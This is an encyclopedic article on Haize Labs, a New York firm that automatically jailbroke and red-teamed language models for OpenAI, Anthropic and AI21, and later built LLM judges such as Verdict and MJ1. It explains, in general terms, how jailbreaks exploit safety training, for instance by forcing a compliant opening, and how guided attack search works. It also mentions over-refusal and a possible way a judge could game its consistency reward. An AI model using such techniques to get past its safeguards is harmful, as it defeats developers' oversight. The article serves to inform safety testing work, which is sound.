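# Haize Labs and its founders Leonard Tang and Steve Li

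## Founding, launch and first funding, 2023 to 2024

Haize Labs was a New York startup that tested artificial intelligence systems by automatically searching for inputs that made them misbehave. Its early customers included OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It later sold software for judging AI outputs and then built its own AI agents. Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company that buys software firms, announced on 17 September 2026 that it had bought the startup, as Dina reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (2026). Most public information about Haize Labs comes from its co-founder and chief executive, Leonard Tang, while his co-founder, Steve Li, has said very little publicly.

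### Refusals, jailbreaks and red teaming

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, the model will continue a request for bomb-making instructions about as readily as a request for a cake recipe, so developers train it again on examples of the behaviour they want. To teach refusals, they pair harmful requests with answers that decline, and adjust the model's internal numbers until declining becomes the more likely continuation. In a March 2024 blog post, Haize Labs described the standard procedure at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as trying to "bake in" defensive behaviour in response to an attack.

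Safety training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so a request that looks unlike the training examples may get through. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, O'Regan describes how engineers at Princeton traced a range of jailbreaks to a single weakness: safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply. If an attacker can force the reply to open with "Sure, let me help you", the model tends to keep complying. Heavier training can make a model refuse harmless requests too, which is usually called over-refusal. A standard example is a model that will not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

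Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix it. A person testing by hand picks something the model ought to refuse, writes a prompt, reads the reply, then rewords the prompt and tries again, perhaps framing the request as a story or a role-play. The tester sends the prompts that work to the developer, who trains the model against them or adds a filter. The DEF CON hacker conference hosted a large public exercise of this kind in 2023. Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT’s safeguards* (2023) covered the preparations. Scale AI, which assigns people to label training data, was building the platform, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was worried about chatbots that leak personal information or give "unbelievably bad medical advice".

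Searching for jailbreaks by hand is hard mostly because there are so many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 different strings of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but gibberish sometimes works as a jailbreak, and no tester would think to type it. In an April 2024 post, Haize Labs described the problem as how to "search the combinatorially infinite space of language" for a prompt that breaks the model.

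Researchers had begun automating the search two years earlier. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged the offensive answers. The researchers then listed 100 noun phrases in the questions that frequently led to offensive replies. Thirty-five of them never appeared in the messages people had written in an existing collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot. This is decent evidence that automated testing covers topics human testers miss, though any answers the classifier wrongly flagged or overlooked would affect the result.

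In September 2024, Brian Huang of Haize Labs said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2* that the team still checked some of its successes and failures by hand, because models that grade other models "can fail in weird ways". In the same episode, his colleague Aidan Ewart made the commercial case for automation. A manual tester spends many hours on a single harmful request, adjusting prompts and verifying outputs. With automated attacks, the team connected to the model, configured a few things and made sure the run went smoothly. Much of the labour goes into writing the attack programs, which the company can reuse on the next model.

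### The founders

Coverage in 2024 named Tang, Li and Richard Liu, all Harvard graduates, as the founders. Only Tang has published enough to show where the company's ideas came from. Tang writes in his conference biography, eMerge Americas' *Leonard Tang*, that he studied mathematics and computer science and that his research included adversarial robustness, interpretability and pitfalls in mathematical reasoning. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered the input to fool it.

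The earliest of his papers on that theme, *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), mixed fractals and other intricate images into the training data of image classifiers. Tang was the fourth of seven authors. The researchers wanted one technique that would improve several safety measures together, since earlier methods tended to improve one and worsen another. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, average error on corrupted images (blur, fog and the like) fell from 50.0 to 30.5 percent. The method barely helped against deliberate attacks. When the researchers altered each image by tiny amounts calculated to cause a mistake, the classifier got 92.9 percent wrong, compared with nearly 97 percent under ordinary training.

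By the spring of 2023 Tang was leading papers himself, still with an undergraduate address. In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, Tang and Ley (2023) tested whether vision models could name a regular polygon after part of its outline was erased. Their program drew shapes from triangles upwards and erased between 10 and 70 percent of the perimeter, either around the corners or from the middle of each side. At 50 percent, both methods erase half of every side, so the images differ only in which half is missing. The full set had 1,260,000 images. They trained four common types of vision model on intact shapes until the models scored above 99.7 percent on new intact shapes, then showed them the damaged ones.

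Accuracy dropped as more of the outline was removed, and when the damage was heavy, the models guessed the same shape every time. Three of the four types also did worse when the sides were missing than when the corners were. People showed the opposite pattern in the psychologist Irving Biederman's 1987 experiments, where losing the corners hurt recognition more. The comparison is loose, as Tang and Ley acknowledge, because Biederman's subjects saw sketches of everyday objects and had to answer under time pressure. Even without the human comparison, the fall from near-perfect scores is a clear example of what Tang later called brittleness, the tendency of a system to change its behaviour sharply after a small change in its input. The models had passed their ordinary test before this problem appeared.

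The month before, Tang, Uberti and Shlomi (2023) studied language models in *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models*. Some developers consider watermarking their models' text, which means using a secret key to nudge the choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-made. The paper examined whether an outsider without the key could tell that a model had a watermark at all. One method was to ask the model for a random number between 1 and 100 a thousand times, then test statistically whether the spread of answers differed from that of the same model without a watermark. Language models are poor random number generators, and each produces some numbers more often than others, so a change in which numbers are most frequent can reveal the watermark. Learning about a closed model purely by questioning it is close to what Haize Labs would sell a year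 later.

None of these papers contains a jailbreak, but they are linked to jailbreaking partly through Andy Zou, a joint first author of the 2021 paper on image training. Zou later helped create GCG, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that in 2023 became one of the first to generate jailbreaks automatically. Tang told The Cognitive Revolution that he and Zou had written "a few papers together back in the day". One of Haize Labs' first publications was a faster version of GCG.

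In that interview Tang also explained why the team started a company. He said many of them had worked on adversarial attacks and robustness as undergraduates, and "a lot of us were going to go on to PhDs". They saw both long-term safety problems and plain unreliability in the AI systems that businesses were adopting, and decided that somebody should find a way to test them rigorously. Tang was a founder speaking to a friendly host eight months in, but his account is consistent with the papers. He had himself won a place on Stanford's doctoral programme in computer science and turned to entrepreneurship instead, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Leonard Tang*.

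There is almost no comparable information about Li. *The Naughtyformer*, a 2022 preprint by Tang, Cai and colleagues on classifying offensive jokes, lists a Steve Li as an author. If he is the co-founder, he was working with Tang more than a year before the launch, but the name is common and nothing in the listing confirms the connection. The later conference version lists the other three authors, Tang, Cai and Wang, but not Li. The company's team page still listed the co-founder Li in that role in September 2026, and he moved to Beacon with Tang. Press reports and profiles do not say which part of the work was his.

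Liu's role is even less clear. The 2024 coverage and several later profiles name him as a founder. But according to DevCuration, a site that tracks technology funding, the team page listed only Tang and Li as founders by the time of the sale. The DevCuration article is reproduced on the *Haize Labs* page of Simplify, a jobs site. If Liu left, nobody seems to have announced when or why. Ewart and Huang, rather than Li or Liu, joined Tang to speak for the company on the podcast in 2024.

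### 2023 or 2024

Sources disagree about when the company began. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* says 2023, citing unspecified company sources. Stage 2 Capital's *Haize Labs* (an investor's job listing) and the profile field on the Simplify page give the same year. Tang, however, told the podcast in September 2024 that "we started the company back in January", and he again put the start in 2024 when he announced the sale two years later.

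The dated evidence fits Tang's account better. The first post on the company's blog, a critique of OpenAI's free tool for spotting harmful text, is dated 10 January 2024. A news item from that September gave the company's age as seven months, which also points to the start of 2024. Still, the critique probably took some work in December, and the founders may have registered the company or begun building before they thought of it as started. That would reconcile the two dates, but it is a guess, which an incorporation record could help check. January 2024 is the safer date for the start of business.

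### The launch

Tang describes June 2024 as the moment the company came out of stealth (working without publicity), though it had already published several technical posts on its blog. In February it had also worked with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to release a public ranking of how well models resist red teaming. Its audience grew in June, when a video it posted with the line "it's a bad day to be a language model" spread widely.

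The technology site VentureBeat ran a story on 20 June, which Best of AI summarized in *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024). The founders said they would turn jailbreaking into a business and find a model's flaws before anyone with worse intentions did. They used the word "haizing" for automatically testing an AI system at scale with inputs chosen to expose failures. They planned to sell it as a service and as subscription software, to model developers and to businesses that build applications on models. Selected users could try a "haizing suite" for free.

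VentureBeat also reported the company's claim that it had jailbroken dozens of models across text, audio, code, video, images and the web. The summary gives no count of attempts and no success rate, so the figure shows breadth but very little about how hard any one model was to break. Anthropic was already a client at launch, which is a stronger sign that the work had value. By September, Tang also listed OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs as clients. The Washington Post covered the company as well, which was unusual for a firm about half a year old.

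### The money

Haize Labs raised a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to professional investors, over the same summer. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the round. The best-supported amount is $12.5 million, which comes from Haize Labs' own recruiting materials, as quoted by DevCuration. Those materials also mention a place in the fourth batch of AI Grant, a programme that backs young AI companies. Tang confirmed the investor on the podcast but gave no amount in that answer. Simplify dates the round to August 2024, while Tang said only "earlier this summer". A listing on the map site Pampam, written in the company's voice, includes "backed by GC, $13M", which is probably the same money rounded up.

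Before that, Haize Labs raised $1.05 million from angel investors, individuals who invest their own money in very young companies, according to a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr on 11 September 2024. The amount is plausible for a company of that age, but it rests on that one report. Accounts of the seed round also mention competing term sheets, which are written investment offers, including one from the investment firm Coatue. These offers are a rumour, as the company's quoted materials mention General Catalyst and AI Grant but no rival bids.

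The same 36Kr item put the company's valuation at $100 million, which is the most widely repeated of these figures and the least well supported. A valuation at this stage is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for their share. If $100 million included the new money, $12.5 million would have bought one eighth of the company, and if it did not, about 11 percent. Either is an ordinary stake for a seed round, so the figure is plausible, but that is the only thing in its favour. DevCuration reviewed the record in September 2026 and found no primary source for a verified valuation and no sign of another priced round after the seed. The sale to Beacon did not provide a figure either, because the two companies kept the price private.

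## Testing models for developers, 2024

The business that General Catalyst backed relied on a search procedure. A tester picks a behaviour the model should refuse, such as helping someone write a fraudulent email. A program generates a batch of inputs meant to produce that behaviour and sends them to the model. A judge (a model or program that decides whether another model's output is acceptable) scores each reply. The program keeps the inputs that came closest to a failure, varies them and repeats the process until it finds a clear failure or uses up its budget.

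### The arithmetic of rare failures

The scores matter because failures can be very rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers the forbidden behaviour and the tester draws inputs at random. The chance that 1,000 tests all find nothing is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so the tester has roughly a 10 percent chance of seeing even one failure. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 tests. A chatbot that received a million such inputs a day would fail about 100 times a day.

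A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. If n random tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate would pass all n tests about 5 percent of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example. That bound holds only for inputs like those tested, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

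Guided search can find failures in far fewer tests than random testing. Suppose a failure needs two unusual features in the request, and each appears independently in one input in 100. Random testing has to produce both at once, which takes 10,000 tries on average. If the judge gives a middling score to replies where the first feature has partly worked, the program can find that feature in about 100 tries, keep it, and find the other in about 100 more, for a total of about 200. This advantage disappears if the judge can only pass or fail a reply, or if it gives high scores for the wrong thing. Because the program deliberately searches for failures, the number it finds is a poor measure of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

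Tang told The Cognitive Revolution that the company's methods usually started with an idea from someone on the team or in the wider red-teaming community, which the team then turned into a program. Some methods needed access to a model's internal numbers, while others used only its replies, which are often all that an outside tester of a closed model gets.

In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations red-team generative AI, practitioners reported limited use of automated tools and widespread distrust of them. Haize Labs was selling to the companies best placed to use such tools, since they had engineers who could inspect the results.

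### Public work

The company's first public target was a guardrail, a check that runs alongside a model and blocks or changes unacceptable inputs or outputs. In January 2024, Haize Labs published "Content Moderation APIs are Really, Really Bad", a critique of OpenAI's moderation service. Developers can send text to the service through its API, a connection that lets one program use another, to find out whether OpenAI's classifier flags the text as harmful.

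Later independent work supports the general complaint. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they missed some hate speech against particular groups and flagged acceptable text. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a replacement for its own moderation model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, and described the new model as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. The January verdict therefore applies to the earlier model.

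In February Haize Labs released the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard, the public ranking it built with Hugging Face. The company said that many attacks in recent research were "extremely contrived" and unlikely to turn up in real use, and that simple classifiers could stop most of them anyway. The complaint is fair, because a model that resists strings of gibberish may still comply with a plausible request in plain English, which is the kind a business is likely to receive. But about a month later the company published a way to run GCG, a method that produces such strings, 38 times faster. By September Tang was describing the faster version as narrow, "quite finicky" and one method among many.

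The leaderboard is also one of the few places where Li's work is visible. Its Hugging Face page, Haize Labs' *red-teaming-resistance-benchmark*, has six edits in its history, including one under Li's name that updated a web address.

A ranking like this compares models on one set of prompts, but a buyer can't tell from it how hard an attacker would have to work. The research organisation FAR.AI addressed this in 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models' safeguards and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get a model's reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found the price alarmingly low for two of the four models it tested.

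In March 2024 Haize Labs turned to what a customer should do with a list of successful attacks. The list is useful evidence of a model's failures, and the usual response is more safety training on those attacks. But one of Tang's colleagues said on the podcast that a model that has learned to refuse a small set of known jailbreaks may not refuse new ones. Anthropic's researchers had the same problem in preliminary experiments. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

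In September, Haize Labs worked with Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, on a different kind of test. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature and watch how the model's replies change. Goodfire said the work showed that this kind of steering can be used to probe a model's behaviour and identify potential vulnerabilities. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. It can also produce behaviour that no typed prompt would, so testers still have to check whether a user could cause the same failure.

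### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, faster model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Both write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Haize Labs had tested them before release, and Tang and two colleagues discussed the testing on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution the day after the release.

One colleague said the team had around a month. Its programs worked through a large, fixed set of harmful requests covering general misuse, such as illegal activity, sexual content, misinformation and fraud. Other testers on OpenAI's list, including professors of chemistry and physics, had the expertise to probe for dangerous scientific knowledge. A fixed set lets a tester compare how each new version of a model responds to the same requests, but it can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

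Tang said new versions of the models kept arriving during the month and that OpenAI's staff answered messages within minutes. Judges scored the models' replies, and people checked those with the least certain scores. The team had signed a confidentiality agreement and would not describe the attacks it used on o1 or say whether it had seen the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users.

OpenAI's account fits this well. In the system card for the two models, a report on their safety testing, OpenAI (2024) wrote that outside testers had access to various versions from early August to mid-September. Some testers were organisations with automated jailbreaking methods, and their work covered harms including illegal activities and misinformation. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways, had less than a month. It got its first version on 26 August and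 finished on 9 September.

The card also reports results from automated attacks that tried to rework requests the models had originally refused into ones they would answer. o1-preview resisted 44 percent of the time and o1-mini 15 percent. OpenAI did not credit the figures to any one organisation, so they are not Haize Labs' score, though they may include its work.

On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, by contrast, o1-preview avoided unsafe answers 99.5 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the requests differ, but a large gap is expected when programs make repeated attempts. A model that resists each independent attempt 98 percent of the time will resist 40 in a row only about 45 percent of the time. The 44 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the programs made on each request.

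The effect of the testing is much less clear. The podcast's host pointed out that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, had posted a jailbreak of o1 within hours of getting access, and asked how that could happen after so much red teaming. Tang replied that "we actually have no idea" what OpenAI did with the team's results. OpenAI might have used them as a final test of the model or put them straight into training.

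According to the card, OpenAI reran jailbreaks that people had written against earlier versions on o1-preview and found a general improvement. It published resistance rates for the automated attacks but did not say whether it trained on the successful ones. Tang's uncertainty is therefore reasonable, and it limits what Haize Labs can claim. The team found failures in a model that OpenAI was still changing, but nobody has shown publicly which fixes resulted from them.

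Timing may be part of the problem. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* said red teaming often happens just before release, when it is difficult to feed the findings back into a product's early design. The o1 testers, however, saw several versions. Outside red teamers worked on a near-final version of the full o1 before OpenAI released it that December, and OpenAI judged that the later changes were small enough for those results to still apply.

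### Anthropic and AI21 Labs

The best record of the work for Anthropic is the 2025 paper on guardrails by Sharma and colleagues. Anthropic's researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples from them, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the model's reply as it appears. Sharma and colleagues thank Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK's AI safety institute for red teaming prototypes. The paper lists Tang, Nimit Kalra and Constantin Weisser as co-authors affiliated with Haize Labs and credits all three with helping to write it.

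The guardrail's best-known result came from a bounty programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a subject. Participants did extract some harmful information, and the prototype refused far more often than later versions. An improved system raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These results are strong, but they don't measure Haize Labs' contribution to the guardrail.

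By May 2025 Haize Labs had put customer testimonials on its home page. Mrinank Sharma, the paper's lead author, called the red-teaming service "extremely valuable", and Shanen Boettcher, AI21 Labs' chief AI policy officer, wrote that the findings "improved our systems". The statements are good evidence that both companies used the service and were content to be quoted. They are of limited help here because Haize Labs selected them for a sales page and neither gives figures.

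AI21 wanted its Jamba 1.5 models to follow a code of conduct, as employees do, and wrote 60 short rules based on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One rule requires the model to reject requests for deceptive or inaccurate content, and another covers content that makes the model appear human. According to *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an account from AI21 on the OECD's website, Haize Labs' researchers generated 1,000 attack prompts for each rule, 60,000 in all. Judges scored the replies, people reviewed the bad ones, and AI21 used both good and bad replies in further training.

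AI21's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI* reports average scores on a scale where 1 means clear compliance and 10 means an extreme violation. AI21 set a goal of 6 for the trained models and 5 after adding a system message, an instruction sent with every request.

| Model | Trained model (goal: 6) | With system message (goal: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 5.906 | 5.062 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 5.449 | 5.070 |

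Both models met the first goal and narrowly missed the second. The instruction helped Large more than Mini and left their scores almost equal. Scores were worst on the rules about transparency, which include not claiming to have emotions or a body. Large averaged 5.671 on these rules even with the system message.

These averages don't show how often a model committed serious violations. A model would average 5 if it scored 5 on every reply, or if it scored 1 on half of them and 9 on the other half, which would mean serious violations in half its replies. The OECD article also describes testing that continued until no reply scored above 5. That conflicts with the average of 5.062, which requires at least one higher score. The article may describe the aim of the process or a later round. Either way, the published averages don't support the idea that testing had eliminated the bad replies.

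The attack scores also don't measure over-refusal, so a model that rejected every request would do very well on them. AI21 monitored a general knowledge test to avoid damaging the models' abilities during training, and as a result sometimes accepted somewhat riskier scores. In April 2025 the company built on the same code with another firm, Enkrypt AI. In *Jamba 1.5a*, Boettcher (2025) discusses why the new model's score dipped on Arena Hard, a test of general helpfulness, and how refusals affected it.

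### Refusals, context and scale

Jobs like these shaped the team's views on safety. Tang and his colleagues said on The Cognitive Revolution that developers relied too much on general rules. A biology question might be routine at a drug company but alarming elsewhere, and its wording alone may not show which. A company's assistant might have to answer one department and refuse another. A bank's assistant would have to follow trading regulations that are irrelevant to most users. Tang accepted that some content, such as sexual material involving children, should be banned everywhere, but he wanted finer distinctions for most of the rest.

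This position is sensible, but it makes automated testing harder. A judge can't assess whether a reply is acceptable without information about who asked and what they are allowed to see. Somebody has to write that down for each customer, as AI21 did with its 60 rules.

Tang also argued that models refused too much in some areas and too little in others. His team had recently asked Claude about discrimination against Asian American applicants in college admissions, and he said a refusal was very likely even though parts of the question had factual answers. He said Meta had gone too far with safety training on Llama 2 and eased off for Llama 3. He also said that models using one family of defences, which interrupts a model when its internal activity looks harmful, could refuse up to ten times as many fairly harmless requests as comparably safe models.

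Developers can sometimes make a model safer on harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI found that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4 percent of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, o1-preview answered 97.6 percent and GPT-4o answered 92.4 percent. A program graded the answers, and both sets are small samples of what people might ask.

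The team thought it was partly true that safety improves as models become more capable, as results like that might suggest. One colleague warned that this could mislead developers into crediting a new safety technique for gains that came from a stronger model. Another cited research in which larger models needed less computing to learn to resist a given attack. But Tang said that "scale actually makes things worse" when describing Haize Labs' own research that summer, which found that more capable models were more vulnerable to one class of attack.

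The evidence suggests that whether greater capability helps a model resist jailbreaks depends on the attack. o1-preview resisted automated jailbreaks far more often than the smaller o1-mini, but the attack in Haize Labs' research worked best on the strongest models. How much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak also matters, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less.

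## From finding attacks to judging answers, 2025 to 2026

An automated search can only find failures that its judge can detect. When Tang discussed the o1 testing in 2024, he said that off-the-shelf judges were badly calibrated and that people should review the uncertain cases. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the replies it labels harmful with 80 percent confidence are harmful. If its confidence is wrong, testers can't tell which cases people should review. Much of the research Haize Labs published over the next two years was about building better judges.

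### Why a judge's mistakes matter

Suppose an application produces 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. A judge catches 90 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 18 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 percent, are right. Harmless replies are so common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless replies, nearly two thirds of its flags would be right.

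This judge could still help a human reviewer, who would read 67 replies instead of 1,000 and miss two harmful ones. Its errors cause more trouble in an automated search, because the judge's scores steer the search. If the judge wrongly flags any reply that mentions medicine, the search will drift towards medical questions and return a long list of false alarms. A developer who trains a model on that list will teach it to refuse harmless requests.

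In *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (2025), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Tang listed several faults of ordinary language-model judges. They invent facts, and their standard for a five out of five differs from a person's. Swapping the order of two answers, or changing part of the scoring instructions, often changes the result. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reported similar problems in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). They added that judges may favour long answers or their own writing, but also noted that automated judges can come close to human levels of agreement.

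### Verdict

Haize Labs' main response was to use more computing power for each judgement, which it called scaling "judge-time compute". *Verdict* (Kalra and Tang, February 2025) described an open-source library for building a judge out of several smaller steps. Many of the library's ideas come from scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise stronger models.

The library's building blocks are units, most of which make one call to a language model with a prompt and a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or safe/unsafe. Each unit specifies the kind of data it accepts and produces, and the library checks that one unit's output fits the next unit's input. This prevents a common failure in which a model writes a paragraph where the program needs a number.

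A unit can also use the probabilities behind a score. Suppose a model gives a 10 percent probability to a score of 3, 50 percent to 4 and 40 percent to 5. An ordinary judge would report 4, but Verdict can report the weighted average, 4.3. The extra detail helps in a guided search, which relies on small differences in score.

Developers arrange units in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. For verification, one unit gives a judgement with an explanation and another checks the reasoning. For debate, two models argue opposite sides, often for three to five rounds, before a judge reads the transcript. Aggregation units then take the average, median or maximum of several results.

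One of the paper's examples rebuilds G-Eval, an existing method for scoring summaries. GPT-4o writes the evaluation steps once, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini follows them to score each summary five times. A final unit reports the average and the variance, a measure of how much the five scores differ. A high variance is a sign that a person should review the case.

Kalra and Tang tested Verdict on three benchmarks. XSTest, which OpenAI had used to check o1-preview for over-refusal, contrasts 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones. In JudgeBench, the judge must choose which of two answers is objectively correct, in subjects including mathematics and coding. ExpertQA contains questions from specialists in fields such as medicine and law, and the judge must decide whether a model's answer is factual.

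| Benchmark | Verdict | GPT-4o alone | Best other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 96.44% | 96.00% | 96.00% (o1 and GPT-4o) |
| JudgeBench | 63.55% | 56.57% | 75.43% (o1-preview) |
| ExpertQA | 79.17% | 64.67% | 69.91% (o1) |

The XSTest result is effectively a tie, since a lead of 0.44 percentage points is two prompts out of 450. The JudgeBench result is more informative because every unit ran on GPT-4o. Four units argued for and against the two answers, and a fifth read the arguments and chose an answer. Together they scored seven points higher than GPT-4o alone. Kalra and Tang write that only the o1 models did better, but their table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly ahead, at 64.29 percent.

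The largest gain was on ExpertQA, where Verdict ran three judges, each followed by a unit that checked its explanation, and took the highest of the three results. With GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o, the same arrangement scored 67.72 percent, better than GPT-4o alone but worse than o1. In his talk, however, Tang said the GPT-4o mini version beat o1 at less than a third of the cost and delay. AI Engineer noted in its annotated version of the talk that the paper does not support that comparison.

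The results are decent evidence that a structured judge can beat a single call to the same model. They don't show which part of the structure helps, because Kalra and Tang used a different arrangement for each benchmark and did not report scores with the checking or debating units removed. Kalra and Tang also took the other models' ExpertQA scores from a public leaderboard. Dev and colleagues cite recent studies in which a simple grader with a written rubric matched or beat more complex methods across several domains. A business would be wise to compare a Verdict judge with one carefully written prompt on its own data before paying for the extra calls.

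### When more judges help

Some of the benefit of combining judges comes from ordinary majority voting. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently. All three are right with probability 0.8^3, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, so the error rate falls from 20 percent to 10.4 percent.

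The gain vanishes if the judges make the same mistakes, because the second and third votes then add no information. If the judges behave identically on half the cases and independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8 percent of the time. Three copies of one model probably share many mistakes, since they learned from the same data. The Verdict paper also describes a jury of different, smaller models, which is a better way to get independent votes. Even independent votes reduce accuracy on questions where each judge is usually wrong. If three judges are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 35 percent of the time.

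If three judges each score an answer 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it, taking the maximum score, as in the ExpertQA test, means one acceptance is enough, whereas a majority vote needs two. Suppose each judge independently accepts 10 percent of the bad answers and rejects 20 percent of the good ones. Taking the maximum, they will together reject fewer than 1 percent of the good answers but accept about 27 percent of the bad ones. Those error rates could be acceptable for a trivia game but dangerous for medical advice, so overall accuracy is not enough to choose a judge.

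### Small models trained to judge

Verdict arranges existing models without changing them, but Haize Labs also trained its own reward models, which are judges whose scores developers can use to train other models. In his 2025 talk, Tang described an experiment with two very small ones: j1-micro, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and j1-nano, with 600 million.

The approach came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The judge first writes criteria for the particular request, then critiques the answer against them. For a refund letter, the criteria might include the correct amount and a polite tone. The company trained the models with GRPO, a method in which a model generates a group of responses to the same prompt and training makes the above-average ones more likely.

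On RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, j1-micro scored 80.7 percent. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini, both much larger models, each scored about 80 percent. Tang said the numbers for the smaller j1-nano were "similar", but AI Engineer found a score of only 62.35 percent for it in the company's code repository. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so j1-nano was far weaker than j1-micro. The j1-micro result is impressive for a model of its size, although it matched older models rather than the best available in 2025.

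In March 2026, *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) introduced a more ambitious judge, for images as well as text. Kumar and colleagues had observed that models tend to attend less to an image as they write more text. Their judge therefore describes the images first, lists the claims in each answer and checks those claims against its descriptions before it applies the criteria and gives its scores. When they only prompted an untrained model to follow these steps, its accuracy rose from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on 500 image-editing cases and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on 500 reasoning cases.

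Training also addressed the model's bias towards whichever answer came first. Before the researchers added a reward for consistency, the model picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, even though each was correct equally often, so at least one sixth of its choices had to be wrong. The researchers had the model judge each pair again with the answers swapped and rewarded it for preferring the same answer both times. This largely removed the imbalance.

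The trained model, MJ1, scored 77.0 percent on a benchmark of 4,000 comparisons, up from 58.5 percent for the model it started from. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3 percent. MJ1 did better on generated and edited images, but Gemini did better on visual reasoning and on conversations that mix text and images. MJ1's overall lead is about 28 comparisons, too small to establish that it is the better judge. Matching Gemini is still a strong result for a model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time.

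MJ1 scored lowest on the mixed conversations, the only one of the four categories with no dedicated training data. That suggests a company with an unusual task would need to collect its own examples. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the consistency reward by writing coherent descriptions that have little to do with the images, though they think this would be difficult.

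### TournO

Judges can also help train models on tasks with no answer key, such as writing or open-ended research. The judge usually scores each answer separately, but this fails when the scores are too similar. If a model writes four answers and each gets 7 out of 10, none is above average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *ArenaRL*, which presents a separate method for training agents, describes the same problem, in which noisy scores hide real differences between answers of similar quality. Its method compares answers with each other instead of scoring them individually.

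Haize Labs' method, TournO, has a model's own answers compete in small tournaments and combines the results with individual scores in training, according to AI Engineer's company profile, which the site checked in August 2026. In the example above, the judge might find that one of the four answers beats each of the others, and training could then favour that answer.

Small tournaments also require far fewer comparisons than judging every pair of answers. For example, 32 answers form 496 possible pairs, but eight groups of four need only 48 comparisons. (These numbers are illustrative, not TournO's published settings.) However, the winner of a weak group may be worse than the loser of a strong one, and a tournament has a winner even when every answer is bad. Individual scores help with both problems if the judge is reasonably well calibrated.

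TournO adjusts the balance between comparisons and scores to reduce overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but not on new ones. The design makes sense, but the profile includes no results, so it doesn't show whether TournO trains better models than simpler methods. The method also still depends on the judge. If the judge is biased toward long answers, for instance, that bias will probably affect the tournament too.

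### Brittleness and randomness

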